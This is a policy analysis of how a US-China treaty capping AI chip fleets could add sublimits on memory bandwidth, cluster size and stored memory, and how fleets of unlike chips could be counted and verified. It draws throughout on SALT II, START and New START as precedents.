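The M fleet has thirteen times the W fleet's capacity in the top row, less than three times in the middle row, and no advantage in the bottom row, where processing limits every fleet.

Epoch AI's example of a GB200 rack serving 100 users allows a more realistic estimate. The rack can start reading the next prompts while it is still writing answers, so a batch takes as long as the slower of its two tasks, arithmetic at about 150 milliseconds and moving data at about 920. Suppose the rack had the same processors but 8.5 times the bandwidth, which is roughly the advantage H20s have over GB200s with equal TPP. Moving the data would then take about 110 milliseconds, so the batch would take the 150 needed for arithmetic, and the rack would produce text six times as fast.

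With 870 users, the extra bandwidth would add nothing because arithmetic already takes as long as moving data. Longer prompts lower that threshold, to about 130 users at 25,000 tokens per prompt.

Reusing stored prompt results increases the gain from extra bandwidth again. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash service on Huawei's chips reused stored results for 97% of its prompt tokens. If the rack did not have to read prompts at all, the extra bandwidth would roughly triple its output even at 870 users. All these estimates use rated speeds and ignore traffic between chips, which would be heavier in a fleet with many more chips.

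Software can also reduce the value of bandwidth after a state has paid for it. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass, so each pass over the weights yields more text. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about three times for a given number of users, and the processors become the limit sooner, instead of bandwidth.

Bandwidth is also of little use without capacity. Groq's chips read about 80 TB a second from memory on the processor, nearly four times Rubin's rate, but each holds only a few hundred megabytes. At 300 MB a chip, a model with 40 GB of weights would need more than 130 of them. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, which also relied on such memory, later had to add external memory as models grew.

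For a state, many copies could mean many AI agents at work in government, industry or the armed forces. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company had enough computing power for about 7 million, but warned that the AI systems of the time could not do everything a human worker does. Copies also help to build better models, because, as IFP points out, developers use them to write training data and to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. A state that used its allowance to run models would therefore still add to its ability to improve them.

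### One huge cluster

A ceiling on a national total does not restrict where the chips are. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s, the most that the 1.58 billion TPP ceiling allows. At full rated speed, together they would take about four months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A tenth of them would take more than three years. The state could therefore use a single cluster to finish a run that the same chips, split across ten sites, could not finish in a useful time. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a set size, two of them at 10²⁷ operations and two at lower limits.

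Serving users does not require clusters this large. Scher and Thiergart estimate that dozens to a few hundred well-connected chips can run a model efficiently, whereas large-scale training links thousands. Epoch AI puts the number for training frontier models in the tens of thousands.

The best fleet for running models makes a poor training cluster. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would fail every 26 minutes, and each restart would take 15 minutes. A cluster of 669,000 H20s with the same TPP would fail every four minutes, before it could finish restarting, so it would make no progress unless its software could replace broken chips without stopping the run. A state that fills its allowance with memory-heavy chips therefore gives up some of its ability to train the largest models, even though its total TPP is unchanged.

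A fleet of H20s does not give up all of its ability to train models. IFP found that Tencent may have used H20s to train a large model, Hunyuan-Large. American rules barred the use of H20s in supercomputers above a certain performance, and IFP calculated that, to comply, Chinese firms would have to spread an order of 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700. IFP thought this unlikely because AI data centres gain so much from scale.

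Building a huge cluster out of weak chips is also hard for reasons that chip specifications don't capture. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after it failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch AI.

Limits on the speed of individual clusters also leave a gap, because clusters of similar speed can differ widely in memory bandwidth. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ operations a second. If that means 16-bit operations, a cluster just under the threshold could have about 100 H100s or about 680 H20s, and the H20 cluster would have eight times the memory bandwidth.

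### How quickly a fleet can change

Gathering existing chips into one cluster takes a site, enough electricity and a network, so the schedule depends on construction rather than on chip factories.

A state that swaps weak chips for memory-heavy ones needs newly made chips, unless it can import existing ones. China could draw on the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in storage in Hong Kong. Each H200 counts as about two 950PRs and has 50% more bandwidth than the pair. If Beijing let them in, a state-wide swap could begin without any factory changing what it makes.

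An American swap could be fast too. Nvidia opened orders for the H20 about four months after a new export rule, although it was adapting an existing design and must have started work before the rule came out. Filling the 1.58 billion TPP ceiling would take 669,000 such chips, about as many chips as Nvidia ships in six weeks at its 2026 rate. Nvidia would have to give up other sales to make them. IFP notes that Nvidia can already sell every chip it can produce, so each H20 takes the place of a stronger chip.

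Epoch AI estimates that Huawei should be able to make about 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026. At that rate, China could fill the 1.58 billion TPP ceiling with 950DTs in about ten months. A ceiling ten times as high would take about eight years to fill at the same rate, or about one year at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2028.

Epoch AI also assumes five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and the finished AI chip, so diverting existing memory production would take about that long to affect the fleet. Adding new production takes much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT had sent samples to chip designers and planned to start mass production in 2026 of HBM3, a generation of memory that Nvidia's H100 used in 2022. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to still be expanding in 2028.

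### Memory in storage

Breakout can also start from parts that are not yet chips. A stack of HBM in a warehouse does no arithmetic, so it has a TPP of zero. A state could keep its fleet at the ceiling, stockpile memory and unfinished processors, and assemble them when it left the treaty or the treaty expired.

China's purchases before the American controls on HBM show how fast a stockpile can grow. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which summarises work by SemiAnalysis, Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and the start of the controls. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in all of the following year.

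Chinese firms bought 13 million memory stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips (Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 2 million). Those chips would have a combined TPP of 20 billion, nearly 13 times the 1.58 billion ceiling, but none of it would count until the memory was built into chips.

Such a stock is less useful than the total suggests. A state cannot add loose memory to chips it already has, because thousands of tiny wires connect HBM to the processor inside the package. The state also needs matching processors, which SMIC or TSMC would have to make beforehand. Memory also goes out of date. Most of the stacks that Huawei stockpiled hold 16 GB each and are too slow for the 950DT, so they can only go into older designs like the 910C. A state that had stockpiled the right memory and processors would only need to package and test them, which should take less than Epoch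 AI's five months.

The American nuclear force of 1974 had a similar reserve. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Ford that the United States was loading its Poseidon submarine missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, because it didn't need more and preferred the extra range. It could have added the rest without building new missiles.

A rule that ignored stored memory would probably help the United States more than China, at least for the next few years, because Nvidia can get far more HBM than Huawei. Huawei needs nearly every stack for chips it wants to sell now, so saving stacks for a future breakout would shrink its fleet today.

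## Sublimits and what each would stop

Well-designed sublimits can close gaps like these by ruling out fleets that concentrate on one capability, while still letting each side choose the fleet it would ordinarily want, such as many weak chips for China and fewer strong ones for the United States. A chip treaty could borrow six forms of sublimit from SALT II.

### The sublimits in SALT II

The outline that Ford and Brezhnev agreed on in 1974 had only one numerical sublimit, 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. According to the State Department's text, it also kept the ban on new land-based launchers and a 1972 rule against enlarging missile silos by more than 10–15%, and it left room for later limits on new types of weapon. The 1979 treaty, as published by the American Presidency Project, went much further.

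| Form of sublimit | Rule in SALT II | Possible counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nested totals | 1,320, of which at most 1,200, of which at most 820 | A total for memory bandwidth |
| Maximum per unit | 10 warheads per land missile, 14 per submarine missile | A cap on each chip |
| Fleet average | 28 long-range cruise missiles per equipped bomber | A maximum ratio of memory to processing |
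| Size cap | No land missile heavier than the heaviest in service | A cap on the largest linked cluster |
| New types | One new type of light land missile | A rule on new chip types |
| Stored spares | One missile for each launcher | A limit on stored HBM |

Each addition ruled out mixes that the outline had permitted. Under the 1974 outline, a side could have put all 1,320 of its missiles with MIRVs on land. Under SALT II, the 1,320 also had to cover bombers armed with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 could be missiles with MIRVs, and at most 820 of those could be on land. A side that built up to every limit would have had 820 such missiles on land, 380 on submarines and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. A side could instead have put all 1,200 missiles at sea.

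The different forms also reinforced each other. SALT II set no total for warheads, but it limited each side to 820 land missiles with MIRVs and ten warheads on each, so those missiles could carry at most 8,200. That maximum would have been 12,000 without the limit of 820, and there would have been no maximum without the limit of ten per missile.

### A total for memory bandwidth

A chip treaty could copy the nested totals by defining a class of memory-heavy chips, for example those with more than 400 GB/s per 1,000 TPP, and letting each side use only part of its allowance for them. But a chip designer could then build a chip with 399 GB/s per 1,000 TPP, much as Nvidia designed the H20 around an American limit, and a side could fill its whole allowance with that chip.

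A limit on total bandwidth avoids this problem because every unit counts. The 1991 nuclear treaty START set a similar limit on missile throw-weight, allowing each side 3,600 metric tons (about 7.9 million pounds), according to the Congressional Research Service. Moscow accepted equal throw-weight in START after rejecting it in 1974, when the Soviet Union had about 14 million pounds and the United States 4.5 million. A limit at START's level in 1974 would have made the Soviets cut by more than 40% and the Americans not at all.

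The three invented chips show what a bandwidth total would do. Chip S has 10 units each of processing and bandwidth, W has 4 and 1.5, and M has 2 and 10. Under a ceiling of 1,000 units of processing, a state could hold 500 M with 5,000 units of bandwidth. Suppose the treaty also limits the fleet's bandwidth to 1,400. A state that wants to use its whole processing allowance with S and M chips can then have at most 50 M, alongside 90 S:

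processing = (90 × 10) + (50 × 2) = 1,000

bandwidth = (90 × 10) + (50 × 10) = 1,400

Under the sublimit, a state could choose as many as 140 M, but it would then use only 280 units of its processing allowance. A fleet of 250 W is well within the sublimit because it has only 375 units of bandwidth. Its owner could still swap some W chips for M until it had about 195 W and 110 M, which would nearly quadruple its bandwidth. The sublimit therefore caps a state's total bandwidth without stopping a weaker side from catching up.

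With real chips, the effect depends on where negotiators set the bandwidth total. The table shows how much of a 1.58 billion TPP ceiling a state could use if it held only one type of chip, under three possible totals. The lowest, 335 petabytes (PB) a second, is the combined bandwidth of the 100,000 H100s that the ceiling allows.

| Chip | 335 PB/s | 500 PB/s | 800 PB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 13% | 19% | 30% |
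| Ascend 950DT | 42% | 63% | 100% |
| Nvidia H200 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Ascend 950PR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia B300 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low limit on total bandwidth would constrain China's best domestic chip, the 950DT, but not the newest American chips, because the 950DT has more bandwidth relative to its processing power. China would have to leave part of its processing allowance unused or mix in 950PRs. With a limit of 500 PB/s, for example, it could use its full processing allowance with about 77,000 of the 950DT and 121,000 of the 950PR.

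A limit of 800 PB/s on total bandwidth would allow a full fleet of 950DTs, which would have 790 PB/s, but not a full fleet of H20s, which would have 2,680 PB/s. The United States could raise its own bandwidth from 234 PB/s with only B300s to 800 PB/s with, for example, 155,000 H20s and 22,500 B300s. That 3.4-fold increase would only match a Chinese fleet of 950DTs. American negotiators would probably prefer a lower limit and Chinese negotiators a higher one.

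A treaty would also need a definition of bandwidth that chip designers could not work around. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 export rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, offers a starting point. It counts all bandwidth between a processor and its DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made of, whether or not the two share a package. It therefore covers graphics cards that use ordinary memory, such as the RTX PRO 5500, which Chinese firms have ordered.

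The definition leaves out memory built into the processor, so Groq's chips, which rely on such memory, would have almost no counted bandwidth. A chip can also reach DRAM in another device over its links, and the rule lets that traffic count as interconnect. A treaty that used the definition for a national total would have to count both. It would also have to accept that better software can generate more text per pass over memory, which would loosen the limit without anyone breaking it.

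### A cap on each chip

A cap per chip is simpler, but it would defeat the purpose of freedom to mix. If the treaty limited each chip in the example to 8 units of bandwidth, both S and M would be illegal, because each has 10. The state with 100 S would have to scrap its entire fleet, even though the fleet's total bandwidth is only a fifth that of 500 M. Only W and other weak chips would remain, so a side that wanted fewer, stronger chips could not have them.

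The cap would not even stop concentration, because a designer could halve M to make a chip with 1 unit of processing and 5 of bandwidth, which would pass. A state could then fill the ceiling with 1,000 of these and have the same 5,000 units of bandwidth as before. It would need twice as many chips and more links between them, but would keep most of the advantage for running many copies of a model.

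The January 2026 rule sets limits of this kind, on TPP and bandwidth, for chips sold to China. That makes sense for an export rule, which aims to keep strong chips from one buyer. A treaty that put the same limits on both countries would ban Nvidia's B300 and Rubin. It would allow every Huawei chip in the comparison and also the H20, which has more bandwidth relative to its processing power than any of them.

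SALT II's limits on warheads per missile were less one-sided because negotiators set them at the highest numbers either side had already tested. The limit of ten for land missiles matched the Soviet RS-20, and the limit of fourteen for submarine missiles matched the American Poseidon. Neither side had to scrap a missile to comply. A cap on memory bandwidth per chip set the same way, at Rubin's 22 TB/s, would ban no existing chip and would not stop a state from filling its ceiling with H20s.

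### A ratio across the fleet

SALT II limited each side to an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles per bomber equipped to carry them. The parties also agreed to put no more than 20 on any bomber type then in service, so for every existing bomber with 20, a future one could have carried 36. The average limited the whole force but let each side design individual bombers as it liked.

The equivalent for chips is a maximum ratio of bandwidth to processing across the whole fleet. For a fleet at the ceiling, a maximum ratio of 1.4 in the invented units has the same effect as a bandwidth limit of 1,400. The two limits differ for a fleet below the ceiling. A state with 140 M has 1,400 units of bandwidth and 280 of processing, so it meets the bandwidth limit, but its ratio of 5 exceeds the maximum of 1.4.

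That difference matters because China would probably be below any ceiling the United States accepted, perhaps for years. Suppose the ratio is 400 GB/s per 1,000 TPP. The 950DT has 500, so a Chinese fleet of only 950DTs would break the rule even if it were a tenth the size of the American fleet and had much less total bandwidth. China could comply by adding one 950PR for every two 950DTs, which would increase its total bandwidth. A ratio therefore makes the smaller side rearrange its fleet without clearly benefiting the larger side, and gives the smaller side a reason to add chips it may not need.

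In *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), Vaddi and Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed a ratio for nuclear weapons that avoids this. They were concerned that Russia keeps many of its warheads on missiles in fixed silos, with four, six or even ten on each missile. The United States could destroy one of these missiles with two warheads, so in a serious conflict it would have a strong incentive to attack them early, and Russia would have a strong incentive to fire them first.

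New START's ceilings allowed about 2.2 warheads for each deployed missile or bomber. Vaddi and Acton wanted a follow-on treaty to lower that ratio significantly by cutting warheads more steeply than missiles and bombers. They thought a ban on MIRVs in silos would be even better, but that Moscow was very unlikely to accept one, partly because those missiles made it cheaper for Russia to match the United States. Under the lower ratio, Russia would probably have to take warheads off some missiles but could choose which. It might also build fewer of its new heavy missile, Sarmat, and rely more on mobile missiles, which are harder to destroy.

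New START capped warheads separately from missiles and bombers, so a side could exceed the ratio between the two ceilings without breaking either one. In 2018 Russia had about 2.7 counted warheads per missile or bomber and still complied, because it had far fewer missiles and bombers than the treaty allowed. A processing ceiling and a cap on total bandwidth would work the same way for chips. They would limit how memory-heavy a fleet at the processing ceiling could be, but a smaller fleet could be more memory-heavy.

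### A cap on the largest cluster

None of these limits would restrict how many chips a state links together. The nearest equivalent to such a restriction in SALT II is its cap on missile size, which barred either side from building a land-based missile heavier than the heaviest already in service. The treaty also limited how far a side could enlarge a silo, since a larger silo can hold a larger missile.

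The silo rule shows why the choice of measure matters. The 1972 version, which the 1974 outline kept, limited growth in a silo's "dimensions" to 10–15%. A silo that grew 15% in both width and depth would gain 52% in volume. SALT II instead capped the increase in volume at 32%, which is about what a silo gains if it grows 15% wider and no deeper.

A cluster cap could likewise limit either the number of chips or total processing power. Under a limit of 10,000 chips, a cluster of Rubins could have the processing power of about 88,000 H100s, and a cluster of 950DTs only about 5,000. A limit on total processing power would be the same for both countries. A cluster of about 32,000 H100s, running at full rated speed with 16-bit numbers, would take a year to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A cap at that level would make such a run slow and visible, although 8-bit training could cut the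 time by about half.

The cap would mainly bind the United States. Scher and colleagues write that AI data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that many are public knowledge. China Telecom's cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs equals about 6,500 H100s, and Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system would equal about 4,100. But the cap could bind China later, because one of its main ways to make up for weak chips is to link very large numbers of them. The cap would hardly affect running models for users in either country, since this does not need large clusters.

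#### Shares of a fleet

The cap could also be a share of each state's fleet. The United States used shares in its January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which controlled where chips could go. The rule's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, covered large cloud companies from the United States and close allies that the Bureau trusted to build data centres around the world. Such a company could place at most 25% of its processing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The shares were measured in TPP, so memory-heavy chips counted for little.

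A company could reach its 25% cap by putting 7% in each of three countries and 4% in a fourth. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the 7% per-country limit would have done little for national security, given the 25% cap and the rule's other security requirements. It recommended keeping the overall limits and letting companies decide how to spread their chips among countries. Treaty negotiators should likewise ask what an inner limit adds once the outer one is in place.

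In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was revoking it, according to the law firm Steptoe. The announcement did not legally end the rule. GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that it was not a final action, and the text remained in the federal regulations while the Commerce Department worked on a replacement. In November 2026 the department restored its earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and added requirements for five more, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department has since formally repealed the rule, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule*. The shares are therefore useful as a model for drafting, but they offer little evidence of how companies would comply.

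A fixed cap limits clusters better than a share of the fleet does, because a share allows larger clusters as the fleet grows. Under a ceiling of 100,000 H100s, a 7% share would allow a cluster of 7,000, which would take about four and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Under a ceiling of 10 million, it would allow 700,000, which would take about 17 days. A share would also let the country with the larger fleet build the larger cluster.

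Shares work better for limits on location. A treaty might let each side keep at most a quarter of its fleet abroad. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese firms rent more than a third of their computing power in other countries, so China would exceed that limit if the treaty counted rented chips as Chinese. A limit on location would still let either side concentrate on memory.

#### Counting a cluster by processing or memory

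The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats clusters with unusual chips differently. It requires monitoring of any group of chips whose processing power *or* memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The memory test is meant to stop developers from hiding training runs by spreading them across many small groups of chips. The table shows how many chips it takes to pass each threshold.

| Chip | Chips to pass the processing threshold | Chips to pass the memory threshold |
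|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 107 | 14 |
| Ascend 950DT | 32 | 9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 17 | 10 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 5 |

A test on processing alone would leave a group of 100 H20s unmonitored, even though it has 7.5 times the memory of 16 H100s. The either-or test covers groups of 14 or more H20s. Rubin chips reach the processing threshold before the memory threshold, so a test on memory alone would miss clusters of the strongest chips.

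The draft uses this test only to decide which clusters need monitoring. If a treaty also applied it to national totals, with a ceiling of 100,000 H100s by either measure, China could have about 55,600 of the 950DT and the United States about 27,800 of the B300. Two Huawei chips would count as one B300, compared with 6.75 under a ceiling on processing alone. DeepSeek's tests put the working rate for text generation at 1.1 to 2.8 for the related B200, but the inferred rate for pre-training is 3 to 6. A national either-or rule would therefore be roughly fair to China for running models but too strict for training them. A separate bandwidth total would let negotiators choose the level for each measure.

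A state could evade a cluster cap by training one model across several sites. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their host computers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. It also bans splitting up clusters to escape the definition.

A limit on link speed alone would not stop a training run split between two sites. At 25 gigabits a second, the sites would need about three minutes to exchange a full set of adjustments for a model with 285 billion weights. If they did this only once every 1,000 ten-second steps, the transfers would add less than 2% to the training time, though the copies of the model would drift further apart between exchanges. To catch such a run, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how they were connected.

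### A rule on new chip types

SALT II let each side test and deploy only one new type of land missile, and it had to be light. To stop either side from passing off a new missile as an old one, the negotiators defined "new" in detail. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Once a side had launched its new missile 25 times, or had begun to deploy it, the design could not change by more than 5%.

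A similar test could treat a chip as new if its TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth or link speed differed by more than 5% from every chip on an agreed list. This would catch changes that a TPP ceiling misses. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but about 76% more memory, so it would count as new. So would the 950DT, if the 950PR were on the list.

Limiting each side to one new type would stop a state from designing a chip around the treaty's limits, as Nvidia designed the H20 around export controls. But it would also freeze ordinary progress, which would seriously harm both countries. Nvidia has already moved from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin, and a freeze would stop it from selling their successors at home. China would be stuck with processors far weaker than the American ones at the time of signing, so it would see the freeze as preserving the American lead. SALT II applied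 its one-type rule only to land-based missiles, and left submarine missiles and bombers much freer.

A weaker version would only require each side to declare a new type before deploying it, so that the other side knew how much bandwidth to count. SALT II had similar rules, such as requiring notice of the first launch of the permitted new missile. The main way to evade such a rule would be to hide part of what a chip can do. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with three, and in SALT II it said it had no plans to go above three. A chipmaker could similarly sell a chip with some of its memory disabled and turn it on later. To prevent this, the treaty could count each type at the full bandwidth its hardware supports, even if the maker had disabled some of it.

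### A limit on stored memory

To limit stored weapons, SALT II barred each side from supplying its launch areas with more missiles than it normally needed, which the parties defined as one per launcher, and from building systems for reloading launchers quickly. The overall ceilings also covered weapons in reserve or in storage. Neither side could have more weapons under construction than a normal building schedule would require.

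For chips, the equivalent would be to let each side keep a working stock of HBM and count anything above that toward the bandwidth total, as if it were already in chips. Each stack in a 910C supplies about 0.4 TB/s, so the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought before the American controls took effect would have counted as about 5,200 PB/s. If the ceiling were 1.8 million H100s, about what China has on its own territory, and the bandwidth total grew in proportion from 800 to 14,400 PB/s, the stockpile would have used up more than a third of that total.

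A sublimit on parts would stop a state from stockpiling them for a breakout while its fleet stayed within the ceiling. China has already used most of its stockpile, so the sublimit would mainly prevent it from building another.

The size of the working stock would be a harder question for the United States. If Nvidia ships 5.9 million chips this year with about 8 TB/s each, and the memory takes five months from the start of production to a finished chip, then up to about 20,000 PB/s of its bandwidth is in production at any time. That is more than the 14,400 in the example. Much of this memory is in South Korea and Taiwan, and many of the chips will go to customers in other countries, so not all of it would count as American. But an equal allowance would still be much tighter for Nvidia than for Huawei. An allowance proportional to each side's output, like SALT II's normal building schedule,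 would fit existing business better but would let the United States keep a much larger reserve.

A state could try to evade the limit by storing unfinished memory or keeping its stacks abroad. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor chip production from the start, including HBM, processors and packages. It would also let the United States and China, which would jointly run the treaty's council, limit yearly chip production so that neither could build up enough capacity for a fast breakout. Broken chips would keep counting until inspectors certified their destruction, and no one could salvage parts from them without permission, which would close off another source of spare memory.

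### How few sublimits would do

Every sublimit takes back some of the freedom the clause gives. The six kinds in SALT II let each side choose its mix only within a narrow range. START added more in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service, its limit of 6,000 warheads allowed at most 4,900 on land and submarine missiles, 1,540 on heavy land missiles and 1,100 on mobile ones. Washington wanted these limits because it considered parts of the Soviet force destabilizing. The limit on heavy missiles halved the number of warheads on them.

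New START dropped the layers of sublimits. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was partly because the two countries worried less about Cold War theories of how a nuclear war might start, and cared more about cooperation and openness than about blocking every possible way to evade the treaty. The United States also wanted flexibility for its own forces.

That precedent is a good argument against copying all of SALT II, but a weaker one against having any sublimits for chips. New START still limited each side's force by two measures, warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. A ceiling on processing plus a total for bandwidth would have the same structure. Relations between Washington and Beijing are also closer to those of the 1970s than to the relative trust of 2010. Dropping the layers had a drawback, since ten years later Vaddi and Acton were still looking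 for a way to get warheads off Russia's silo missiles.

Chips also change much faster than missiles. The H20, for example, arrived within months of a new export rule. Detailed rules about chip types would soon be out of date, while limits on processing, bandwidth and cluster size would still apply to new chips.

Three additions to the TPP ceiling would close the gaps that memory-heavy fleets, giant clusters and stockpiles open up:

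- a total for memory bandwidth, including memory built into the processor and memory reached over links
- a fixed cap on the processing power of any one linked cluster
- a rule that HBM above a working stock counts toward the bandwidth total

A cap on each chip would disadvantage the side with stronger chips, and a ratio would add little to a limit on total bandwidth. The only useful rule on new chip types would be a requirement to declare them. If total bandwidth is limited, the cluster cap can be based on processing power alone, because no state could fill its allowance with chips like the H20.

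With a ceiling of 1.58 billion TPP, a bandwidth total of 800 PB/s and a cluster cap of 32,000 H100s, the costs would fall as follows.

| Sublimit | Cost to China | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth total | None for a full fleet of 950DTs, but a successor with more bandwidth per TPP could not fill the ceiling | None for its newest chips, which would use less than a third of the total, but it could not switch its whole fleet to chips like the H20 |
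| Cluster cap | At most about 63,000 of the 950DT in one cluster | Its largest data centres would have to run as several separate clusters |
| Stored HBM | It could not build another stockpile like the one of 2024 | Nvidia and its suppliers would have to report and limit their stocks |

The cluster cap would be the hardest sublimit for Washington to accept, because American companies have built their largest data centres to train on all the chips at once. If a treaty already banned training runs above a set size, as several proposals would, negotiators could leave out the cap. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were computing, which is harder than checking how many share a network.

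## Counting and verifying fleets of unlike chips

Inspectors only have to count to check a ceiling on a single kind of weapon. Under a free mix they also have to identify each item, because the treaty gives different types different values. A thousand Nvidia Rubins would use 140 million TPP of a country's allowance, while a thousand of Huawei's 950DT chips would use only 8 million. If the treaty also limits memory bandwidth, inspectors have to check each chip's bandwidth too, which is hard to guess from its TPP.

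### The missing word at Vladivostok

The value of a whole force can depend on what a treaty counts as one unit. On the second morning at Vladivostok, according to the State Department's record, Ford offered to count each bomber-carried ballistic missile with a range above 700 km as one launcher under the 2,400 ceiling. This would have constrained the United States little, since neither side had such a missile. But the Americans were developing long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, for their bombers.

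After a break, Brezhnev summed up the deal and left out the word "ballistic". By his summary, a bomber carrying missiles with a range of more than 600 km would count as one launcher for each missile, so a bomber with 15 missiles would count as 15 launchers. Neither Ford nor Kissinger objected, and Kissinger promised a written version "exactly as the General Secretary has summed it up".

The Soviet draft of the note used the same wording. Lodal warned Kissinger that this wording now covered American cruise missiles, of which a bomber could carry 10 to 20, and that he must challenge it. A force of 120 bombers with 20 missiles each would have used up the entire ceiling of 2,400 if every missile counted, but only 5% of it if each bomber counted once.

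In the State Department's text, the final note of 10 December still covered all "air-to-surface missiles". A former member of Ford's National Security Council staff recalled in *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok* (Los Angeles Times) that the Soviets refused to reopen the point and the talks in Geneva deadlocked. He blamed carelessness by Ford or Kissinger, though he had never seen the notes of the meeting. SALT II settled the matter in 1979 by counting each air-launched ballistic missile separately and each bomber with cruise missiles once, within the sublimits on such bombers.

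If a chip treaty limited only the bandwidth of "high-bandwidth memory", the parties could disagree about whether Huawei's 950PR counts. Huawei uses that name for the chip's memory, but Epoch AI doubts that it fits. A fleet of 197,500 of these chips would count for 316 petabytes a second if the memory qualified and for nothing if it didn't. A limit on all memory bandwidth, whatever the memory is called, would avoid the dispute.

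### Giving each chip a value

A treaty could rate chips by their design or by their speed in tests. SALT II mostly used design. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode until the fuel ran out, according to the American Presidency Project's text. But a missile that either side had tested beyond 600 km counted as long-range.

The same pair of rules would suit chips. Test speeds depend on software, so a state could have its chips rated while the software was poor and improve it afterwards. Design ratings can change too, as Huawei's did for the 950DT. Under a 1.58 billion TPP ceiling, China could hold about 245,600 of these chips at the current, lower rating, compared with 197,500 at the speed Huawei first announced. Replacing a chip's rating with any faster test result would discourage makers from understating its speed.

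Makers also sell the same processor with different memory, as Huawei does with the 950PR and 950DT. The nuclear treaties offer two ways to handle this:

- **Counting by type.** SALT II adopted the rule that the Americans had wanted for MIRVs, under which one tested launcher put its whole type in the MIRV count. The treaty also counted all the ICBM launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.
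- **Counting what is there.** New START counted the actual number of warheads on each missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side listed the warheads on individual missiles, and inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and check.

If a treaty counted every Ascend 950 as a 950DT, it would credit a fleet of 950PRs with 2.5 times its real bandwidth. Huawei would then have a reason to make the two easy to tell apart. Similarly, under SALT II, an aircraft of a heavy bomber type escaped the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such features. A chip with part of its memory disabled could likewise get a lower value only if the maker had cut the connection permanently, since software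 could restore memory that software had disabled.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, far fewer than it could carry, because both sides usually kept bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would have found an empty aircraft. A chip treaty that counted only what inspectors could easily see would undercount memory in the same way.

### Broken, stored and rented chips

Article VI of SALT II applied the limits to weapons in use, in reserve, in storage, mothballed or under repair, and counted them until their owner dismantled or destroyed them. The treaty parties named a few exceptions, such as 177 old American Atlas and Titan I launchers that were already partly dismantled. A chip treaty could also count all chips, in use or not, until they are dismantled or destroyed, and list exceptions at signing, such as chips too old to matter.

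Storage is a harder case because the precedents differ. New START did not limit the number of stored missiles, but it required each one to have a unique identifier and to stay at specified sites away from the launchers. It also capped the launchers, without which a spare missile is of little use. A stored chip needs only a server and electricity to run, and these are much easier to get than a missile silo. The SALT II rule is therefore the safer model. It would count the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, adding about 9.5 billion TPP to China's total, a third of what it has on its own territory.

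Rented chips have no good nuclear parallel. Article XII of SALT II barred each side from circumventing the treaty through other states, but nobody rented out missiles. If a chip treaty counted chips only against their owner's country, Chinese firms could keep renting American-owned clusters in Malaysia beyond China's ceiling. If it counted them only against the user's country, the total would change whenever a contract ended. The treaty could instead count long leases of whole clusters against the user's country and everything else against the owner's, but inspectors would then have to audit what cloud companies provide to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to enforcing American export controls, rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

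### When chips enter and leave the count

Under SALT II, a bomber counted once it left its assembly plant, and a submarine's launchers counted once the submarine began sea trials. Under New START, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. The equivalent moment for a chip is when it leaves the packaging plant, which joins the processor to the memory. Many of Nvidia's chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Taiwan would have to admit inspectors, and the treaty would have to specify which country's total includes a chip that no one has bought yet.

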